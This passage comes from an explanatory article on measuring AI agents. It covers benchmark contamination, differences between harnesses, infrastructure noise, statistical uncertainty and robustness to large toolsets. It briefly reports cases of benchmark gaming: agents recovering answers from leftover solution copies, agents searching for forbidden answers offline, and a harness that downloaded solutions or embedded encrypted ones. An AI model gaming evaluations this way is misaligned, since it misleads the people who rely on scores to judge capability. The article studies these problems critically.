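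Answers can also leak from sources other than history and the web. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered working code from leftover copies of the finished software, both in training and on the FeatureBench coding benchmark, so those copies had to be removed too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites research in which agents kept looking for answers after losing network access, but did so less when the prompt named the forbidden sources.

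Cutting an agent off from the web makes the test less like ordinary use, where an agent can read documentation and search for known bugs. For FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis instead leaves internet access on, checks the record of each run, and gives a score of zero if the agent looked up the original solution. Agents can still do legitimate research, but the result depends partly on a language model's judgement of what counts as copying.

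Designers of web-navigation benchmarks must also decide whether to allow outside lookup. Dong and colleagues note that operators of self-hosted sites can block it, whereas on the live web finding information is part of the skill. For live sites, they suggest recording the dates of tasks and reference answers. An agent that finds the benchmark's answer key hasn't done the task, even though looking up information such as a shop's current price is legitimate.

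Blocking lookup does nothing about training, so benchmark makers also try to use tasks that no model has seen:

- *Tasks dated after training.* SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding recent issues. Each new model can make the existing tasks too old, and Chen and colleagues consider these collections too small and narrow to represent the full range of repository work.
- *Tasks written from scratch.* Datacurve kept its solutions to DeepSWE's tasks out of the projects themselves. Epoch AI says that this "limits" contamination, which is a fair word for it, because Datacurve has published the solutions and later models could train on them.
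- *Private tasks.* Cursor draws the tasks for its benchmark from its own coding sessions. As with FrontierCode's private tasks, outsiders can't check them for faults.

Tuning is harder to rule out, because a developer can tune an agent without seeing an answer. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition says it checked that its training tasks came from different repositories than those in SWE-bench Pro. That removes one form of tuning, though the training tasks could still resemble the benchmark in other ways. Scale Labs, which publishes leaderboards for SWE-bench Pro and other tests, features a model only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. The most useful check for a buyer, and the one that alerted Poolside, is whether an improvement also appears on other tests of the same ability.

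### Public and private scores

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to compare how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar code. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 276 tasks from companies' private codebases, and 858 tasks that Scale AI holds back. If models do well on the public tasks only because they have seen them, they should score lower on the private ones.

They do fall. The first two rows below are Scale AI's results from 2025. The later ones come from copies of its leaderboards by two other sites, Wombatech (2026) for the Claude models and Morph (2026) for Meta's Muse Spark:

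| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

A lower private score may reflect harder tasks. Scale AI describes the private set as "complex, industrial-grade code", and company software may be less well documented than a popular open-source project. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.5's score fell by 22.5 points and Opus 4.6's by only 4.8, and memorisation explains it only if the newer model had memorised much less. With 276 tasks, a private score can vary by about six points in either direction by chance, which is enough to account for Opus 4.6's whole drop. The harness also varied. Morph notes that the top three public results came from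 one whose maintainers didn't close off a route to the fixes until March 2026, so copying may have raised some public scores.

New issues from the public projects would also help test for memorised fixes. Suppose a model passes 60% of the old public tasks and 50% of the private ones. If it also passes about 60% of new public issues of similar difficulty, memory of old fixes probably doesn't explain the gap, and the private code is probably harder or less familiar. If it passes only 50% of the new issues, the old score was probably inflated.

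For the newest agents, even a raw comparison of public and private scores is missing. Scale Labs lists three agents with scores above 99% on a second version of SWE-bench Pro, which is built from public repositories, but it lists no private counterpart. A team that tests agents on its own finished code changes already has a private test set, provided its code has never been public and it removes the later commit history before the agent starts.

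## Separating the model's ability from its harness and from chance

Even if an agent earned its score without copying or remembering any answers, the score still depends on the harness, the computer that ran the test, and partly luck, though people usually credit the whole score to the model.

### One model in nine harnesses

Gorinova and colleagues collected the entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, whose version 2.0 had 89 command-line tasks:

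| Harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| TongAgents | 71.9% |
| Droid | 69.9% |
| Crux | 66.9% |
| Mux | 66.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% |

The leaderboard gives margins of error below three points for all of these entries except Crux, which has none listed, so chance can't explain a spread of almost 22 points. Gorinova and colleagues call this a failure of discriminant validity, because a score meant to measure the model's ability shouldn't change this much when the model stays the same. When two models are run in different harnesses, their scores measure each model and its harness together.

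Each row of the leaderboard names both the model and the harness, so the error arises when someone leaves out the harness and attributes the score to the model alone.

All six authors work at Tessl, which sells tooling for coding agents and benefits if buyers believe that the harness matters. That doesn't affect the leaderboard's figures, but the table isn't a controlled experiment. Different companies entered the harnesses, and the highest and lowest results both have problems.

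Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that ForgeCode, the top-scoring harness, had downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, and they rescored those runs to zero. They didn't name the model in their announcement, so it's unclear whether the 79.8% includes the correction. They also removed another harness, OB-1, whose program contained encrypted solutions.

Faulty tasks lowered the score of Claude Code, the bottom-ranked harness. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points, more than any other pair of harness and model the maintainers showed. The other harnesses probably gained too, but the spread between harnesses on sound tasks is likely well below 22 points.

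A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% in Google's harness, Gemini CLI, and 70.3% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.6 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's harness than in Terminus 2.

### Slow harnesses and unsuitable ones

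Some score gaps between harnesses are mostly differences in speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, Terminus 2 and OpenAI's Codex. With the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

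More than half of failed runs ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models. These timeouts matter to someone waiting for an answer, but may not matter to someone who leaves an agent working overnight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours per task, and the leading models rarely reach the limit. Its pass rate is therefore a better measure of what an agent can eventually do, but is less useful to someone who needs an answer quickly.

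In other cases a harness seems to suit one model and not another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. It passed 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, their own minimal harness, and 34.9% in the more elaborate R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview (a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), which was trained in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there, passing 34.4% compared with 31.4% in nano-agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a still larger gap of nearly 48 points for a single model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

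### Why average harness effects look small

Controlled studies usually find that the model matters much more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus 2 and its developer's own harness, with three attempts per task. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

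That ratio depends on the models studied, which ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Few buyers are choosing between those two. The gap between harnesses was 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

Averages also hide how well particular models and harnesses fit together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates these effects by splitting a score into parts:

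score = μ + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

Here μ is the overall average. The model effect is a model's average across all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect is a harness's average across all models minus μ. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's average over repeated runs after subtracting μ and both effects.

Suppose model A scores 70% in harness X and 50% in harness Y, while model B scores 50% in X and 70% in Y. Both models average 60%, and so do both harnesses, so the average effects of model and harness are zero, even though each model scores 20 points lower in one harness than in the other.

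Real data show milder versions of this. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, each harness's average effect was smaller than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 5.3 points between harnesses. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first in a harness that added a reviewer and last in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. The models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the exact ranks are unreliable, but that model's drop from 93.6% to 82.1% was statistically significant.

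*Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, found mixed evidence that stronger models depend less on their harness. Their scores varied less between harnesses on a lenient measure of success (a correlation of −0.73 between strength and variation), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16). Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten models.

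### The computer that runs the test

Even with the model and harness fixed, the score can depend on how much memory the agent has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the engineers raised the computing resources from the benchmark's recommended amounts, strictly enforced, to no limit, the pass rate rose by six percentage points.

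The pass rate rose for two reasons. Under strict enforcement, a brief spike in memory use could shut down the test container, and 5.8% of runs failed because of such infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut these errors to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly changed because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway.

Above three times the recommended amounts, the agent began to succeed in ways it couldn't before. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but otherwise crashes the container before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which style of solution gets credit.

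The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure this. Gorinova and colleagues cite a similar finding from AI21, another model developer. In more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, AI21 found that container allocations could materially change the pass rate even when the model and harness were fixed.

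### When the harness belongs in the score

Gorinova and colleagues agree that it makes sense to test whole systems, since people use whole systems. They object only to relying on these tests alone and to crediting the results to the model.

What counts as noise therefore depends on how the score will be used. A company buying Claude Code as a finished product wants Claude Code's prompts, tools and retry rules to affect the score, because its staff will be using them. For this company, the harness is part of the construct. For a company that plans to put a model into its own harness, a score from someone else's harness contains construct-irrelevant variance, and the best remedy is to test the candidate models in the harness it will use. Researchers who track how models improve over time need to keep the harness constant, or at least record when it changes. Epoch AI, for example, significantly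 upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so anyone comparing scores across that date has to check which version each model used.

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require every submission to state the exact model, harness version, environment and dataset version. They would also require at least one comparison that changes something other than the model, such as the effort setting. On some models, this setting controls how much computation goes into each answer, so two entries with the same model name may have used different amounts.

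They also want separate tests of a system's components, much as programmers test individual functions as well as the whole program. Such tests would help developers, who can't tell from a failed task alone whether the model, the context or a tool caused the failure. The tests would be less useful to a buyer who can't change the components.

### The luck of which tasks are in the test

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. If an agent passes 80% of 500 tasks, and the tasks are independent random draws from a larger pool, the standard error is

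√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either way, so the agent's pass rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 66 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the margin at the same pass rate is almost 10 points.

These margins are often too narrow. SWE-bench Verified isn't a random sample, and no formula corrects for that. Many of WebArena's 812 tasks share a template, and an agent that fails one task is probably more likely to fail others built from the same template. The benchmark therefore provides less information than 812 independent tasks would.

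When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks they both pass or both fail don't help show which agent is better. Suppose one passes 400 of 500 and the other passes 410. If the second agent passed 30 tasks that the first failed, and failed 20 that the first passed, its lead is weak evidence that it is better, since 50 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in five. If it passed everything the first agent did plus ten more, its lead is stronger evidence, since ten coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 times. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a leaderboard publishes only the totals, 80% and 82%.

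### The luck of a single run

Repeating the same test also gives different results. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses the next piece of text. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

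Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the randomness, though it is meant to. Small rounding differences in how computers process many requests at once can still change a word, and the agent's later words depend on its earlier ones. In one Django task at this setting, two runs of the same agent had identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

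Assuming the typical variation in this study, a tester would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, and 36 runs of each to detect a difference of one point. The models in the study were open ones with pass rates below 65%, and the leading agents may vary less. More runs reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. A hundred runs on 66 tasks would give a very precise score for those tasks but would not reduce the uncertainty about how the agent performs on others.

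An agent with a steady average can also perform erratically on individual tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes six runs of an early agent that each solved between 17% and 19% of a SWE-bench subset but together solved 32.7%. In InfoOrgBench, three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra had averages within 0.4 points of each other, but the score on a single task changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across three attempts at the same web-application task from the same starting state. A buyer can use a stable average to compare models, but a user who delegates one task can't rely on it to predict the result.

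### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe robustness across repeated runs:

- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

where both averages run over all the tasks. For k = 1, both are the ordinary pass rate.

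Testers don't know pᵢ, so they run each task m times and count the successes, cᵢ. They calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 80%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

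Pass@5 and pass^5 can be far apart. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Two agents with the same pass rate can also differ. Suppose that both average 90%:

| | Chance of success on each task | pass@2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
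| Agent A | 90% on every task | 99% | 43% |
| Agent B | 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 98% | 58% |

Agent A has a 90% chance of passing any task on each try, so it passes a task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Agent B always passes half the tasks and has an 80% chance per try on the rest. Its probability of eight straight passes is 100% on the first half and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, on the second, for an average of 58%. But Agent A is slightly more likely to pass at least once in two tries.

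Agent B's advantage applies only when the same task comes up repeatedly, such as a refund request that many customers make. If a user gives each agent eight different tasks picked at random, both agents have a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Agent B's other advantage is that a user could learn which half of the tasks it never fails and check only its work on the other half.

Which measure matters more depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. A programmer with thorough tests can run an agent five times and keep the patch that works, so pass@5 is relevant. An unattended agent that issues refunds has to get each one right the first time, because a correct result on another run doesn't help a customer who received the wrong amount.

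### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Repeating a task under identical conditions doesn't show how an agent handles rephrased requests or tool failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well 15 models cope with both. They publish their results through HAL, the university's agent leaderboard. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in them.

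Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request.
- Tools failed with a probability of 20%, for instance through timeouts.
- Tools kept their functions but used different names and data formats.

For each change, the robustness score is the new pass rate divided by the original one, capped at 1. An agent whose pass rate falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

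Most of the models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording requests caused more trouble, and its effect varied a lot between models, though the newest ones were generally somewhat better. This is surprising because a failed tool seems like a bigger obstacle than a different phrase. The reason may be that a timeout produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while a misread request produces no warning.

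The researchers also measured how consistently each agent passed or failed the same task. If an agent passes a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. Consistency was low to modest for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that doesn't necessarily make them better, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA.

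The study gives good reason to test more than the pass rate, but its details are less certain. It used one harness for each benchmark, and a different harness might have handled errors or ambiguous wording better. It had 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The cap at 1 discards chance improvements after a change but keeps chance declines, which makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

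The changes were also mild compared with what an open-ended assistant faces. A paraphrase keeps the same goal, and a renamed tool still does the same job. The agents never had to choose among many tools from unrelated domains.

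## Testing agents when neither the tools nor the domain is fixed

General AgentBench tests whether fixed toolsets make agents look more robust than they are. It takes tasks from seven existing benchmarks and gives the agent the tools for all seven at once.

### How General AgentBench works

Li and colleagues sampled 496 tasks from four domains:

- *Search*: 124 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, and 65 tasks from WebVoyager.
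- *Coding*: 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 80 from Terminal-Bench.
- *Reasoning*: 75 tasks from MathHay, which require calculations with figures scattered through long documents.
- *Tool use*: 50 tasks from Tau2-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, and 52 from MCP-Bench, where it has to coordinate several real-world tools.

General AgentBench provides its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. It has 35 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through this standard. Together they offer 301 tools, including 34 for biomedical research, 21 for NASA data and 14 for airline bookings. Every tool works during every task, so an agent asked to change a flight can run a shell command or look up an asteroid instead and get a valid reply.

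Ten models attempted the tasks in two settings, with three runs in each. In the baseline setting, the agent had only the tools from the task's own benchmark. In the general setting, it had all the tools and one prompt for every kind of task. The original benchmarks' graders scored both settings.

The general prompt doesn't name the domain, but some tasks include a policy document for their domain. An agent that has just read an airline's rules on refunds can tell what kind of request to expect.

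### How far the scores fell

Every model's reported average was lower in the general setting, by between 7% and 31% of its baseline score. GPT-5 had the highest average in both settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest reported drop:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, own tools | GPT-5, all tools | Sonnet 4.5, own tools | Sonnet 4.5, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
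| WebVoyager | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| MathHay | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2-Bench | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |
| Reported average | 60.9 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 45.0 |

Sonnet 4.5's 7% drop is an artefact of how Li and colleagues calculated the averages. Almost all the averages give equal weight to the four domains, but the baseline averages for the two Claude models give equal weight to the seven benchmarks. If the domains are weighted equally in every average, Sonnet 4.5 goes from 45.1 to 45.0. So Sonnet 4.5 lost practically nothing, while the other nine models lost between about 10% and 31% of their average score.

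Even Sonnet 4.5 was affected, though, doing much worse on MCP-Bench but making up for it on the two search benchmarks. Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved on WebVoyager. In one search task, the agent had to find details of a language model that classifies the sentiment of text. With only web search, it took six turns to find the model and learned little about it. With access to every tool, it found one for searching Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and then fetched the model's full record. A fixed toolset can therefore understate as well as overstate how well an agent would perform in use.

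GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 also shrank in the general setting, from almost 16 points when each task came with its own tools to two points when the models had the tools for all tasks at once. A buyer who chose a general assistant by the baseline scores would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's advantage.

### Which drops are larger than chance

GPT-5's pass rate fell from 40% to 36% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two tasks out of 50. On Tau2-Bench it fell from 60% to 32%, a difference of 14 tasks out of 50. At a pass rate of 40%, the standard error for 50 tasks is about 6.9 percentage points.

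If each setting had used a separate sample of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be just under ten points. The Tau2-Bench drop is about three times that, and the SWE-bench drop is less than half of it. Using the same tasks in both settings should make the comparison more precise, but the SWE-bench drop of two tasks would still be weak evidence.

The pattern across models is better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, nine of the ten models did worse with all the tools and the other stayed the same. On MCP-Bench, all ten did worse. The results aren't independent, since the models faced the same tasks in the same harness, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them did worse.

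Li and colleagues report much smaller errors. The margins in their main results, such as 1.02 points for GPT-5's SWE-bench baseline, measure variation between three runs but not the error from sampling 50 tasks. They also estimated sampling error by repeatedly redrawing tasks from their results, and got standard errors of 2 to 5 points for SWE-bench, which are too low for a model that passes about half of 50 tasks. For Tau2-Bench, they report a standard error of 2 to 4 points but also a 95% interval of about 18 points either way, which would require a standard error of about nine points.

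Some baseline scores don't fit the described procedure either. DeepSeek-V3.2's SWE-bench baseline of 35.0% would require 52.5 passes in 150 attempts. The baseline may have used a different number of tasks or runs, in which case the two settings are less closely matched than they appear.

The baselines are also low. GPT-5 passed 40% of the SWE-bench Verified sample, whereas the smaller GPT-5 Mini scores almost 60% on one leaderboard for the full benchmark. The sample may have been unusually hard, but a weaker harness probably contributed. Comparing a General AgentBench score with a developer's published score would therefore overstate the effect of the extra tools.

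### Why the scores fell

Adding 287 tools to an airline agent's 14 changes several things at once. The prompt changes, and the tool descriptions take up about 64,000 tokens, so the agent has much more to read before it starts. It may also call an irrelevant tool or find a better one for the task.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues try to separate the cost of a longer context from what they call tool confusion. They counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools from outside the task's own domain:

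| Benchmark | Calls to outside tools | Score with own tools | Score with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5% | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| MCP-Bench | 8% | 81.4 | 66.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 9% | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp | 13% | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Tau2-Bench | 40% | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| WebVoyager | 50% | 42.3 | 32.3 |

They attribute the drops on Tau2-Bench and WebVoyager mainly to confusion, because the agent often called outside tools. Where it rarely did, they think the longer context is the more plausible cause.

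The figures support this only weakly. If outside calls caused most of the decline, drops should be larger where those calls were common, but Terminal-Bench had the largest relative drop and few outside calls. An outside call isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The search for the sentiment model succeeded because the agent used a tool from another domain. Showing that agents were confused would require reading the runs to check whether the outside calls hindered them.

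In a second experiment, the researchers shortened the tool list for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tool-use tasks. They first cut each description to one line, then removed the descriptions, and finally removed tools that no successful run had used. This reduced the list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, but the score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. They conclude that the longer context explains little of the drop.

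That is a reasonable conclusion for this model and these tasks, but it conflicts with the paper's explanation of the results on MCP-Bench, which supplies half of the tool-use tasks. The paper attributes those results to context. The experiment also never restored the original small toolset, since even the shortest list contained tools from every domain the benchmarks needed. Its starting score of 34.8% doesn't match the main results either, where the same model averages about 53% on the tool-use tasks.

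Two more results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the ten models on three ordinary tests of long-context reading, but it lost 27% of its General AgentBench average. Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on those reading tests and lost almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell from 61.3% to 24.0% on MathHay, which has no tools of its own, so the agent could have ignored all 301 tools and worked from the documents, as it did in the baseline.

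### Control runs that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would keep the model, prompt, tasks and grader fixed and change only what accompanies the task's own tools. The scores here are invented to show how to read the results:

| What the agent gets | Invented score |
|---|---|
| The task's own tools | 60% |
| Its own tools and 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text | 57% |
| Its own tools and other tools that cannot help, with descriptions of the same total length | 45% |
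| All the tools, again at the same length | 50% |
| All the tools and a label naming the domain | 58% |

In this example, the extra length lowers the score by three points and the useless tools lower it by another 12. Replacing some of the useless tools with helpful ones recovers five points, for a total loss of ten. Telling the agent what kind of task it has recovers eight of those ten, which would mean that its main problem is recognising the domain. If that information made no difference, the developer should look for another cause, perhaps tools with similar names.

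A test that adds only useless tools from unrelated fields could miss the mistakes that similar tools cause. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a set of 100 artificial tools that includes several kinds of distractors. Some are near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Some are right for the job but premature, such as a tool for updating a calendar event when the agent doesn't yet know which event to update. Others come from unrelated fields such as payments or security.

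Cost is one obstacle. Li and colleagues estimate that running all the tasks once with all the tools cost $342 for GPT-5 and $2,772 for Sonnet 4.5, because the agent rereads the long tool list at every step. At those rates, five conditions with three runs each would cost roughly $5,000 for GPT-5 and $42,000 for Sonnet 4.5, though the conditions with short tool lists would be cheaper. A company testing one assistant could use fewer tasks and only the tools it plans to offer.

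### Whether more time or more attempts help

Li and colleagues tested whether agents that struggle with a large toolset could recover if they kept working. Whenever one of five models tried to stop, it was told to check its work and continue, up to a set amount of context. Qwen3-235B's score on the search tasks rose from 5.1% to 20.1% as its limit grew from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, then slipped to 18.1% at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the tool-use tasks fell from 48.9% at the lowest limit to 30.3% at the highest. Some agents had a correct answer but lost it when they had to continue.

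Running the agent several times made a correct answer more likely, but the agent couldn't reliably pick it out. On the tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.1% with one attempt and 80.9% when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct (pass@4). When the model chose a winner by comparing its own attempts in pairs, it scored 56.0%, slightly below its single-attempt score. The same method raised its score on the search tasks from 26.6% to 32.7%.

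These results bear on whether a larger budget can make an unreliable assistant more reliable. They don't show that the large toolset is the cause of the problem, because the researchers didn't repeat the experiments with each benchmark's own tools. An agent with 14 tools might also reason further and abandon a correct answer.

### Other tests that change the number of tools

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, ran 250 tasks with three sizes of toolset. The smallest contained only what the task's writer considered necessary. The middle one had more than 220 tools, and the largest more than 550, whose descriptions took up about 140,000 tokens. Two models completed all three conditions with the same method of calling tools:

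| Model | Necessary tools | 220+ tools | 550+ tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |

Neither model did worse after the first increase, and Qwen improved, apparently because the extra tools offered other ways to do the tasks. Both did much worse after the second. Claude Sonnet 4 may have run short of room in its context window of 200,000 tokens, but that explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which had a window of one million.

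Lei and colleagues also report that GPT-5's score fell from 68.1% to 23.4% when it was given 220 tools instead of only the necessary ones. But GPT-5 used its normal tool-calling feature in the first condition and wrote its calls as plain text in the second, so the number of tools may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o with 220 tools and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 550 also have exactly the same overall score and the same three scores by difficulty, which looks like a copying mistake.

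*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, includes one of the control conditions that General AgentBench lacks. It simulates office, shopping, travel and finance software with more than 300 tools, and adds irrelevant tools to the list step by step. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse once the list passed 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance. This fits the idea that newer or stronger models handle long tool lists better, though the benchmark has only 47 tasks.

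Although the agents coped with the list of tools, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 55.3% of the tasks, while people using the same tools completed 93.6%. The agents' most common mistake was to assume that nothing was left over from earlier sessions. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added what the user wanted and paid without checking the cart, so it bought the banana too. GPT-5 often gave up after a temporary tool error and explained why the task couldn't be done. Both mistakes could also happen with only a few tools.

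### Loading tools only when the agent needs them

All these tests show the agent every tool description from the start. Many products no longer do this, partly because they have too many tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's catalogue has more than 2,000 tools, whose descriptions would take up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has more than 18,000 tools, far too many to show at once.

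The usual solution is to give the agent a tool for finding tools. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) starts with no descriptions of external tools. If it needs a database, it searches for something like "database query tools". The harness compares those words with the names and descriptions in its catalogue and adds only the matches to the agent's context. Other systems compare meanings instead of words, so a search can find a tool even if its description uses different words.

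Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, reports that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% on internal tests with large tool libraries, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. These figures come from the feature's launch announcement, which doesn't describe the tasks or give margins of error. Opus 4.5 may have gained less because it already handled long lists of tools better, or only because it had less room to improve.

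OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a test of the model on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of multi-tool tasks, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected. Tool search used 47% fewer tokens than showing every tool description, with the same accuracy. This suggests that long descriptions weren't reducing GPT-5.4's accuracy much, although it doesn't show how the model would have done with only the tools each task needed.

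In ComplexMCP, by contrast, loading tools on demand did serious harm:

| How the agent got its tools | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions from the start | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Agent searches whenever it needs a tool | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| One search at the start, 60 tools | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| One search at the start, 30 tools | 13.5% | 11.3% |

The tasks help explain why, since an agent may have to speed up the network, look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and obtain permission before it can send a message in one of the simulated applications. A search for "send a message" is unlikely to return a tool for unblocking contacts, and an agent that doesn't know the tool exists won't search for it.

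GPT-5.4's version of tool search avoids part of this problem because the model is always shown a short list of the available tools and looks up only their details. In ComplexMCP, the searching agent was shown only the search tool. This could account for much of the contrast, but the models, tasks and search quality also differed. Running ComplexMCP with a visible list of tool names would be an easy way to test this explanation.

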